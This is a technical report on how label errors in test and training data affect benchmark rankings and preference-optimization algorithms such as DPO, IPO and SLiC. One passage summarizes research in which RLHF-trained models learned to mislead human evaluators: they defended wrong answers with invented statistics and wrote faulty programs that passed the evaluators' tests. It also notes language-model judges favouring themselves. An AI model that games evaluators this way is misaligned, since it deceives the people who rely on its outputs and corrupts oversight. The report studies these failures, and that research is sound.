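Image classification lets researchers directly measure how models pick up label errors, because people can usually tell what a photograph shows. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined the test sets of ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that were implausible given a trained model's predictions, and five crowdworkers checked each flagged item, or each of a sample in the largest datasets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. In ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the share was about 6%, and a smaller check by experts suggested that it might be closer to 20%.

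For 1,428 of the ImageNet photographs, the crowdworkers agreed on a different label from the original. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 published classifiers on these photographs alone, first with the original labels and then with the corrected ones. NASNet-large, a big network, fell from 1st place to 29th, while ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last place to 1st.

With preference pairs, correcting the labels would automatically reverse the models' ranking on the mislabelled items, since a model that agrees with 70% of the wrong labels is right on only 30% of the pairs. But ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a classifier can give neither the wrong label nor the right one. NASNet-large gave the wrong label so often that it must have learned something about how the annotators erred. It was not trained on these photographs, but it may have learned the errors from similar mistakes in the training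 labels, or its designers may have favoured versions that scored well on the faulty test. Northcutt and colleagues could not separate these explanations from each other or from a third, that larger networks may perform less well when the test labels no longer follow the pattern of the training labels.

Part of the result may come from how the errors were found. The predictions of another network, ResNet-50, determined which photographs the algorithm flagged and which alternative label the crowdworkers saw. This gave ResNet-50 and similar networks an advantage on the corrected labels, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to 2nd. But this advantage cannot explain the whole result, because the smaller ResNet-18 finished ahead of ResNet-50.

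Correcting the labels across the whole ImageNet test left the ranking of the 34 classifiers largely unchanged, because only 2.9% of the photographs with a clear answer were mislabelled. Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labelled photographs at random to imitate a worse dataset. Once the mislabelled share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 scored higher than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, while ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones. Audits of preference data suggest that far more than 9% of labels are doubtful, though many of these concern matters of taste and have no correct version.

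A model that has learned people's weaknesses can also mislead them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers: choosing between two answers to a question about a long passage and arguing for the choice, and writing short programs. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on rewards that imitated human judgments. For the questions, they trained one reward model on evaluations of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they first observed that people checking code mostly ran two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

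Paid evaluators then judged answers from the models before and after this training, without knowing which model they were judging. They had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program.

| | Questions, reward from evaluations of arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
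| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance with invented statistics, and at writing faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than PPO itself.

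The evaluators' error rate depended on which model they were judging, so a single noise rate cannot describe them. Suppose two models are each right half the time, and evaluators accept 80% of the right answers from both. If they also accept 41% of the first model's wrong answers and 65% of the second's, they approve 60.5% of the first model's answers overall and 72.5% of the second's. The second model would still have a clearly higher approval rate if it were right only 45% of the time.

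The experiment shows a large apparent gain where there was almost no real one, but it compares a model only with its own earlier version, so it does not show two algorithms swapping ranks. The tasks were also hard for the evaluators, who were wrong on about 40% of questions before training. Still, the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes was ordinary, and nobody designed it to mislead. An algorithm that is better at maximizing such a reward could beat a rival in human tests without giving better answers.

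### Language models as judges

Human evaluation of eight algorithms is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge instead. Different judges can give quite different results. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that five judges between them put three different models in first place on MT-Bench. One of the models, Qwen, tied for first when it judged itself but came last in the judges' consensus.

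*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates the size of this kind of favouritism by adding a term for the judge's bias to the Bradley–Terry model. It finds that GPT-4, judging on MT-Bench, gave models from its own provider a bonus of 0.411. On the usual Bradley–Terry scale, that would turn an even match into a 60% win rate. Collecting more verdicts from GPT-4 would only measure the same biased preference more precisely.

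The judges differ widely in their other biases too:

- Position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the win rate of the response in one position strayed from 50% when each pair appeared in both orders. The figure was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model.
- Length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for longer responses in cheap models and none in frontier models.
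- Style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found style biases between 0.10 and 0.76, and warns that they could disadvantage models whose training text contained less formatting.

Some of these biases threaten a ranking more than others. If a researcher randomizes the order of the two responses, a preference for the first position favors each algorithm equally often, so it acts much like random label flips. A preference for length or formatting does not average out, because algorithms differ in how long and how heavily formatted their models' responses are.

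The finding on length is reassuring for researchers who can afford a frontier judge, but those who fine-tune small models on a tight budget may well choose a cheap one. They can't detect a length bias from the verdicts alone. If A's responses are longer and keep winning, either A is better or the judge favors longer responses, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that comparison data cannot separate the two without a further assumption. A small sample of human labels can supply some of the missing information.

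Adding more judges does not necessarily help. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study, compared language-model judges with human votes on the same pairs of responses. The judges tended to disagree with people on the same pairs as one another, and a majority of five judges did no better than the best single judge. A vote cancels only the errors that the voters do not share, which also limited the eight reward models that voted on Anthropic-HH.

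A judge that agrees with people at a high rate can still rank two algorithms wrongly. Suppose A deserves to win 52% of its comparisons with B. A judge that is right on 95% of them, but makes all of its errors in favour of B, would give A only 47%. A judge that makes random errors on 20% of comparisons would give A 51.2% and, with enough comparisons, rank the two correctly.

### Why many rankings survive

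Still, rankings are often more stable than scores. The ImageNet ranking held after its labels were corrected. Dorner and Hardt also point to a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by the original procedure. Classifiers scored lower on it, but their order hardly changed. The second result is only limited evidence about labels, because repeating the procedure could also repeat its structured errors.

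Language-model judges can also agree. In *CyclicJudge*, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order on MindEval, a benchmark with domain-specific scoring instructions. Specific instructions may reduce the effect of a judge's stylistic preferences on its scores. The models' scores also varied less across scenarios on MindEval, which would make any ranking more stable.

A general argument for optimism is that judges disagree most when two responses are about equally good, and that mistakes on such pairs matter little. Brocai and Becker (2026) found this pattern in rankings of texts, where it limited the effect of disagreement on the order. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the same pattern for human labels. But *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* tested the argument against a threshold fixed in advance, and the judges and data in the study did not meet it.

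The argument is also weaker for comparisons between alignment algorithms. The 34 ImageNet classifiers ranged from small networks to very large ones, and differences in size and design can produce accuracy gaps too large for a few wrong labels to reverse. Researchers who compare DPO with IPO or KTO usually start from the same model and train on the same pairs, so the results may differ by only a point or two. With 200 prompts per dataset, as in Yeh and Li's test, chance alone can move a win rate by about seven points in either direction, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

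## Why wrong training labels harm some algorithms more than others

Wrong training labels can also change how algorithms rank before any test takes place. Two algorithms that train on the same wrong label change the model by different amounts, largely because their loss functions differ.

### A flipped label inside DPO

Let the margin $m$ be the implicit reward of the truly better response minus that of the worse one. If the label is correct, DPO's loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. A flipped label swaps the two responses, so the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The gradient weight, which determines how strongly the pair affects the model's update, is $\sigma(-m)$ for a correct label and $\sigma(m)$ for a flipped one.

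At the start of training, the margin is zero, and correct and flipped labels both have a weight of 0.5. When the margin reaches 2, a correct label has a weight of 0.12 and a flipped one 0.88, so one flipped pair has as much influence as about seven correct ones. Liang and colleagues warn that this weighting can amplify the harm from wrong labels.

Suppose 25% of the labels are random flips and the model cannot tell which. There are three correct labels for every flipped one, so the margin keeps growing as long as a flipped label pushes less than three times as hard as a correct one. The ratio of the two weights is $\exp(m)$, which reaches 3 at $m = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. At that point the model gives the better response a 75% chance of winning, which is exactly the share of labels that favour it. For a noise rate $e$, the margin settles at

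$$m = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

If every label named the better response, DPO would widen the reward gap between the two responses without limit, because no label would penalize a wider gap. This is its weakness on clean data. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tracked DPO during training on two datasets and found that it kept widening the gap while making both responses less likely than under the reference model. A moderate number of flipped labels restrains this growth. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, their reward model's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

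Real preferences are rarely unanimous, and Liang and colleagues prove a version of the result that allows for this. If a share $p$ of correct labels favours a response, flipping a share $e$ of the labels moves DPO's fitted probability for that response from $p$ to $p + (1-2p)\,e$. With 25% of labels flipped, 90% becomes 70% and 60% becomes 55%. The fitted probability stays on the same side of 50% as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

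These calculations assume that the model learns a common margin for similar pairs, but a large model that sees the same data several times can also memorize individual pairs. Nothing then stops DPO from pushing the margin of a flipped pair far below zero.

### IPO and SLiC settle elsewhere

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, write DPO, IPO and SLiC as a single formula into which one can insert different loss functions. IPO's loss is $(m-\tfrac12)^2$ for a correct label and $(-m-\tfrac12)^2$ for a flipped one. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

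$$(1-e)\big(m-\tfrac12\big) + e\,\big(m+\tfrac12\big) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{1-2e}{2}$$

Flips therefore shrink IPO's target by the factor $1-2e$. SLiC's hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, pushes with constant force until the margin reaches 1. As long as correct labels outnumber flipped ones, they win every contest below 1. Above 1 only the flipped labels still push, so the margin settles at 1 whatever the noise rate. (This ignores SLiC's regularization term.)

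| Random flips | Where DPO's margin settles | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 1 |

IPO is still sensitive to a wrong label. Its gradient on a flipped pair grows in proportion to the model's disagreement with the label, while DPO's weight can't exceed 1. IPO is protected because its target margin is never large, and a researcher could offset the shrunken target by choosing a smaller $\beta$.

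So an algorithm can perform poorly on clean and noisy data for different reasons. With clean labels, it can overfit, and DPO is the most prone to this of the three. With noisy labels, the wrong ones can cancel or corrupt what it learned from the right ones. Avoiding one problem is little indication that an algorithm will avoid the other, so the ranking can change.

The differences between DPO, IPO and SLiC take time to appear, however. All three losses are nearly linear when the margin is close to zero, so each flipped label cancels one correct label. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is flipped, the average gradient falls to $1-2e$ times its value with clean labels under every algorithm. Flipped labels therefore slow all three by the same proportion if training stops early.

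### Losses built for wrong labels

Several algorithms change DPO's loss to limit the harm from flipped labels. Let $z$ be the margin in favour of the response labelled "chosen", and let $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ be DPO's loss. Then $z=m$ for a correct label and $z=-m$ for a flipped one.

**cDPO** (conservative DPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as only probably right. For an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$ it mixes the loss for the label with the loss for its opposite:

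$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)$$

This lowers the gradient weight by $\varepsilon$, so a pair stops pushing once the model's confidence in the label reaches $1-\varepsilon$. The cap prevents the model from becoming certain of a label it has memorized, but it does not undo the flips. With 25% flips and $\varepsilon$ = 25%, the margin settles at 0.5, lower than plain DPO's 1.1. (Liang and colleagues print the two weights the other way round in their appendix. Training on that formula would favour the rejected response, so it is presumably a misprint.)

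**rDPO**, from Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If the true flip rate equals $\varepsilon$, the average of this loss over flips is exactly DPO's loss on the correct label. The numerator averages to

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m) - \varepsilon\ell(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) - \varepsilon\ell(m)\big]$$
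$$= \big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell(m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)$$

and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves $\ell(m)$. The proof needs every pair to have the same chance of a flip and the researcher to know that chance. If the true rate is 25% and the researcher assumes 10%, rDPO behaves like DPO with 19% flips. The correction is also right only on average. On any single pair, rDPO's weight never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so a model that can memorize has an even stronger incentive to memorize wrong labels than under DPO.

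**ROPO** adds a second term, with a constant $\alpha$ that Liang and colleagues set to 14:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[\ell(z) + \alpha\,\sigma(-z)\big]$$

The new term needs no estimate of the flip rate $e$, because its average over flips, $(1-e)\,\sigma(-m) + e\,\sigma(m) = e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(-m)$, is smallest in the same place for any $e$ below one half. But trained on this term alone, a model would learn to always favor the majority's choice, even if only 51% of people prefer it. Liang and colleagues keep some of DPO's loss partly because they worry that this would discriminate against minorities. The method still assumes that a label which strongly contradicts the model is probably wrong.

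ROPO changes the training data as well as the loss. It drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, samples three new responses from the model for each dropped prompt, and adds a pair in which one of the original responses is preferred to one of the new ones. On one dataset, 60% of the pairs selected by ROPO's loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% for DPO's loss.

**Dr. DPO** (distributionally robust DPO), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes how the losses of different pairs combine:

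$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

A pair has less influence on training when the model assigns its label a low probability, and a smaller $\beta'$ strengthens this effect. With $\beta' = 1$, minimizing this loss over a whole dataset is equivalent to minimizing the average of ROPO's extra term.

**Hölder-DPO**, which Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne published in 2025, replaces the logarithm in the loss with powers of the label's probability. A logarithm grows without bound as that probability approaches zero, while a power stays finite. This change is meant to produce a redescending estimator, in which a data point's influence vanishes as it becomes more extreme. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO both give less weight to labels that the model rates as improbable, so they rely on the model being right more often than those labels. If the model has learned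 a bias that the annotators share, both methods will give less weight to correct labels that contradict that bias.

The table shows the gradient weights at a margin of 2 and the value where the margin settles for DPO and four of these losses. The true and assumed flip rates are both 25%.

| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Where the margin settles |
|---|---|---|---|
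| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| cDPO | −0.13 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| rDPO | 0.62 | 1.38 | No limit |
| ROPO, $\alpha=14$ | 0.40 | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$, before normalization | 0.10 | 0.10 | No limit |

Losses that cancel the flips completely also restore DPO's behaviour on clean data, including its tendency to overfit.

### How two algorithms can trade places

Suppose each algorithm's score falls in a straight line as the noise rate rises. Algorithm A starts at $a_A$ and loses $k_A$ points for each percentage point of noise, and B starts at $a_B$ and loses $k_B$. The lines cross at

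$$e^* = \frac{a_A - a_B}{k_A - k_B}$$

In an invented example, algorithm A scores 66 when trained on clean labels and loses 0.5 points per point of noise, while algorithm B scores 63 and loses 0.3.

| Noise rate (illustrative) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 10% | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| 15% | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| 25% | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| 35% | 48.5 | 52.5 |

We would see the ranking reverse only if the algorithm that is better on clean labels also deteriorates faster, and the lines cross at a noise rate that occurs in practice. If A had started at 75 with the same slopes, the lines would not cross until 60% noise, and nobody would see a reversal.

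### Tests with injected flips

To measure these slopes, researchers flip a known share of the training labels and retrain each algorithm. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* did this for DPO, cDPO and its own method, GDPO, using each to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to write plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. GDPO and cDPO used "soft" labels, which record how confident a rater is that one response is better. GDPO multiplies the margin by $2\hat p - 1$, where $\hat p$ is that confidence, so a pair rated as a toss-up has no effect on training. The scores are win rates against plans from a larger PaLM 2 model.

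| Injected flips | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

Every algorithm's score falls, but the ranking stays the same. cDPO, which was designed to handle noise, ranks last throughout and loses the most, 5.3 points against DPO's 3.6. It seems to do poorly here because it stops widening the margin as soon as it matches the soft labels, and many of the soft labels in this dataset are only moderately confident. In a separate test, cDPO was the best of the three on average at predicting which response the rater preferred, so it wrote worse plans despite having learned the preferences well.

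The evidence for a stable order is weaker than it looks in the table. Each figure comes from a single training run and 861 test plans, so chance alone could move it by about 2.5 points in either direction. That is more than GDPO's lead over DPO in any row. The larger PaLM 2 model also supplied the labels, wrote the opposing plans, helped choose the checkpoints and judged the results.

Liang and colleagues ran a broader test. They trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, on three datasets: UltraFeedback, Alpaca Comparison (general instructions with scores from GPT-4) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts, labelled by people). They flipped none, 20% or 40% of the labels and used GPT-4 as the judge. Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, the win rates were:

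| Injected flips | DPO | IPO | rDPO | cDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 64.2% | 63.4% | 59.9% | 74.9% |
| 20% | 59.3% | 60.9% | 60.5% | 55.9% | 74.1% |
| 40% | 55.3% | 56.8% | 59.0% | 52.6% | 73.0% |

ROPO won in all 18 cases, and cDPO again had the lowest average. The ranking of the other three methods changed with the rate of injected flips. Excluding ROPO, DPO was best in five of the six combinations without injected flips and in none at 40%, while rDPO went from best in none to best in five, as rDPO's formula predicts.

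The largest change occurred when Llama-2 was trained on TL;DR. DPO began 2.6 points ahead of IPO and ended 16.4 points behind, as DPO's win rate fell from 56.8% to 35.2%. With 500 test posts, the final gap is far too large to be chance, but the initial lead could be. If the win rates are treated as independent samples, none of the four algorithms is clearly ahead of another in one result and clearly behind it in a different one. The case for rank reversal therefore rests on the pattern across the six combinations rather than on any single pair of results.

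The tuning procedure also favoured rDPO and cDPO. Liang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and $\beta$ without injected flips and kept those values, but they retuned the flip rate that rDPO and cDPO assume for each noise level. They did not retune DPO or IPO. A larger $\beta$ or a shorter run might have protected DPO, since the harm grew with training. With 20% flips on TL;DR, the Mistral model trained with DPO won 56.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data and 48.6% after three. Without injected flips, Llama-2 improved from 49.0% after one pass to 53.6% after two.

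ROPO's wins are harder to interpret because it differs from DPO in three ways. Liang and colleagues tested the parts separately for Mistral on UltraFeedback. With only the new loss, ROPO scored 89.2% to DPO's 90.6% when no labels were flipped, and 87.6% to DPO's 86.2% when 20% were flipped. The ranking reverses, but each gap is only 1.4 points, and DPO's score without flips comes from a published model that another team had trained.

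Noise changed the order of the algorithms in one experiment but not the other, mainly because the initial gaps between them differed in size. On the planning task, cDPO began seven points behind DPO, and flipping labels changed that gap by less than three points. In the broader test, DPO, IPO and rDPO began within two points of one another on average, so modest differences in how quickly their scores changed with noise were enough to reorder them.

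Other factors can matter much more than flipped labels. On the planning task without injected flips, IPO won 56.2% of comparisons and DPO won 83.2%. On the "helpful" part of Anthropic-HH, with new response pairs and labels from the same PaLM 2 model, IPO won 91.1% and DPO won 86.2%. The researchers used a different $\beta$ for IPO in each case, so both the data and $\beta$ may have contributed to the reversal.

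### When flips do little harm

Shen and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion, describing reward models as unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped. They trained four models on each of four datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy.

These percentages understate the loss, because a model that guesses already scores 50%. If a reward model was right on 70% of pairs, keeping 95.4% of that accuracy leaves it at 67%, a small loss. Keeping only 78.9%, as Llama-2-7B did on Anthropic-HH, would leave it at 55%, so it would lose about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

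Accuracy can also understate this kind of damage. It depends only on which response gets the higher reward, but a language model trained on those rewards is also affected by the size of the gap, which random label flips shrink. Halving every reward has the same effect on the ideal trained model as doubling $\beta$, which keeps that model closer to the reference model. Reward models can therefore seem robust when tested for accuracy, even though language models trained on the same labels write noticeably worse responses.

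Im and Li try to establish when flips matter at all. Their theory describes each prompt by its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the language model. Prompts with one correct answer form a cluster around one direction, and prompts with the opposite answer form a cluster around another. Training stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, they prove that the error on new pairs stays close to zero for any flip rate up to

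$$\tfrac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of training pairs and $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. The $O$ means "up to a constant factor". With more data, the tolerable flip rate approaches one half. With loose clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2e)^2\big)$, apart from logarithmic factors. Flipping 25% of the labels then multiplies the requirement by 4, and flipping 40% multiplies it by 25.

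They checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B to agree or disagree with two sets of statements. One set expressed a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that cannot communicate). The average embeddings of the two answers were 5.1 apart in the safety set and 18.3 apart in the acausal trade set. Accuracy on the acausal trade set held steady until a larger share of labels was flipped, while accuracy on the safety set soon began to fall in a nearly straight line. A smaller model separated the answers less and was less robust to flipped labels.

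The theory gives DPO, IPO and SLiC the same form of guarantee, and all three showed similar trends in the experiments. This fits the argument that they behave alike while margins are small, and suggests that flipped labels need not change the ranking of standard algorithms when training is short and preferences are clear. But the guarantee covers only which answer the model favours, and the proof considers only answers of a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. The algorithms could differ more on long responses to open-ended prompts. Im and Li recommend losses designed for noise, such as Dr. DPO, for poorly separated data, but leave studying them to future work.

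### Injected flips land on labels that are already noisy

Im and Li chose these statements over Anthropic-HH because they believed that 25% to 30% of its labels were already wrong. Most tests with injected flips ignore this problem. Suppose a dataset has a noise rate $b$ before the experiment, and the researcher flips a random share $i$. Some of the flips hit wrong labels and correct them, so the total noise rate is

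$$b(1-i) + (1-b)\,i = b + i - 2bi$$

If 25% of the labels were already wrong, the column that a paper labels "0%" has 25% wrong labels. Injecting 10% noise raises the share to 30%, not 35%. Injecting 20% raises it to 35%, and injecting 40% raises it to 45%.

This affects rankings because it hides the part of each line below the dataset's existing noise rate. In the invented example, A is better below a noise rate of 15% and B is better above it. On a dataset with 25% wrong labels, B would win in every column, including the one marked "0%", and a researcher would wrongly conclude that B is better on clean labels as well as noisy ones. Injecting flips would only move the noise rate further above 15%. To compare the algorithms below 15%, the researcher would have to remove or correct suspect labels, as Yeh and Li did.

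Liang and colleagues suspect that the TL;DR dataset was already noisy, because ROPO beat DPO by 16 points on it with Mistral even when no labels had been deliberately flipped. They may be right, since humans labelled TL;DR and the gap was much smaller on the two datasets labelled by GPT-4. But ROPO also trained the model on new pairs built from its own responses, which could have helped even if every label had been correct.

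The planning experiment largely avoids the problem, because the model that judged the plans had also labelled the training pairs. Its "0%" is therefore close to a true zero relative to that judge, but not relative to people, who agreed with the judge on only 81.3% of plans in a separate check. Researchers can rarely have both a clean baseline and a human standard.

Shen and colleagues found indirect evidence that some datasets contain more wrong labels than others to begin with. As they flipped more labels, the confidence of reward models trained on Anthropic-HH and on LMSYS, a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, fell towards 50% sooner than on the other two datasets. They suggest that Anthropic-HH may have had more noise at the start. But it also contains many pairs of similar responses, and close calls between them could produce the same pattern even if no labels were wrong.

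### Errors that depend on the pair

Injected flips also tend to be the wrong kind of error to test with. They are random, so they give rDPO the conditions its proof assumes. Im and Li also tried Bradley–Terry noise, drawing each label with probability $\sigma(\Delta r/\omega)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap and a larger $\omega$ makes the annotators less certain. Their theoretical and experimental results were much like those for random flips. But under this noise the better response in every pair is still more likely to be labeled the winner, so these errors are among the milder kinds.

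Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, allow each pair its own flip rate. Let $p = \sigma(z)$ be the model's probability for the label and $\varepsilon_x$ the flip rate estimated for that pair. Their algorithm, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing this label after a possible flip. When $\varepsilon_x$ is zero, the loss is the same as DPO's. When it is one half, the pair has no effect on training. Above one half, the gradient reverses, so training favours the response the annotator rejected. If every pair has the same $\varepsilon_x$, FA-DPO gives flipped and correct labels at a given margin the same relative weights as rDPO. Unlike rDPO, it reduces both weights as the margin grows.

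A small logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the two responses' lengths, their likelihoods under the language model, and their implicit rewards, using the average and absolute difference of each. Xu and colleagues reason that long or convoluted responses tire annotators, who then make more mistakes. They first rely on the language model's early judgments, made before it has had time to memorize wrong labels, and then alternate between training the estimator and training the language model.

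Their guarantee that the method recovers the right policy depends on accurate flip rates, which are hard to estimate from the labels alone. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $\varepsilon_x$ with $1-\varepsilon_x$ leaves the loss unchanged, so a model that is wrong about a group of pairs can fit the data as well as one that is right about them, as long as the estimated flip rates change to match. Only the starting point and the early stage of training favour the correct model.

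The regression also cannot represent a length bias, where annotators make many mistakes when the shorter response is better and few when the longer one is. It uses only the size of the difference in length, so it assigns the same flip rate whether the label favours the longer response or the shorter one. It can still model annotators making more mistakes when lengths differ greatly.

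## Eight algorithms ranked on original and on cleaned data

The most direct way to find out whether bad labels change a ranking is to train several algorithms on a dataset as published, train them again on a cleaned copy, and compare the two rankings. Yeh, Tao and colleagues came close to this in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), which introduced HH-Clean. They flipped the labels that all eight reward models opposed and deleted the "harmless" pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the label. Judging by the shares they published, this flips about 7% of the labels in Anthropic-HH and deletes about 8% of the pairs. They kept the other disputed pairs because many reflect differences in taste.

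But the win-tie rates of 71% to 77% compare each of the four algorithms only with the same algorithm trained on the original data. Each rate is based on 100 prompts, so chance could move it by about eight points. Ties also count as successes, so two identical models would score above 50%.

### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

Yeh and Li later built PrefCleanBench, which does contain the results needed to rank algorithms, although its main purpose is to compare 13 methods of cleaning preference data. The benchmark covers four datasets: Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF (prompts written to draw out harmful answers, labelled by people with help from AI) and HelpSteer2 (a small set labelled by crowdworkers). Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B with DPO on every cleaned version, then trained the same model with seven other algorithms on the data cleaned by the two best methods.

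Some of the 13 methods use GPT-4o to judge which response is better. Others use either a committee of six public reward models or models trained on the dataset itself. The rest use rules of thumb based on factors such as the prompt's complexity. Several methods come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips their labels. The table shows the average reward DPO models received from a separate gold reward model.

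| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o opposes the label: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o opposes the label: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of the committee opposes it: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of the committee opposes it: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
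| The whole committee opposes it: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| The whole committee opposes it: flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Keep only the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Five of the methods come in both a removal and a flipping version, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal produced the higher reward in 16 of them. Flipping a label helps only if the annotator picked the wrong response, and it makes things worse if the label was right. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected and 50 that it had accepted, and found that many of the rejected ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so swapping the labels doesn't help. The exception was on Anthropic-HH, where flipping beat removal for the pairs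 that the whole committee opposed. This fits the same explanation, because the earlier hand study had found that plain mistakes were common among such pairs.

Removing the pairs that most of the committee opposed gave the highest average reward on all four datasets, well above GPT-4o alone. Yeh and Li suggest that when both responses are harmful, GPT-4o picks one more or less at random and so keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee splits its vote and is more likely to remove them. But if six models voted at random, four or more would oppose the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than GPT-4o. A simpler explanation is that six models cancel some of one another's errors.

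The gold reward model may also favor the same responses as the committee, in which case the circularity objection would apply again. It was not a member of the committee, and another outside reward model, OffsetBias, also ranked majority removal first on all four datasets. A third outside model, QRM, which is related to a committee member, ranked it first on only two and gave its highest score on UltraFeedback to the model trained on uncleaned data.

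### The order before and after cleaning

The table below ranks the eight algorithms by the average rewards that Yeh and Li published. Yeh and Li do not rank the algorithms themselves, so the ranks and the values of Kendall's tau are this report's own calculations. "Cleaned" means the version of the data without the pairs that most of the committee opposed.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Eight algorithms form 28 pairs, and if $D$ of those pairs change order,

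$$\tau = \frac{(28-D)-D}{28} = 1 - \frac{D}{14}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about zero on average.

| Rank, original → cleaned | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 2 |
| IPO | 2 → 3 | 8 → 8 | 6 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| SLiC | 3 → 2 | 5 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 6 → 4 |
| CPO | 4 → 4 | 7 → 5 | 8 → 7 | 1 → 8 |
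| AOT | 5 → 5 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 2 | 7 → 6 |
| ORPO | 6 → 7 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 6 | 2 → 1 |
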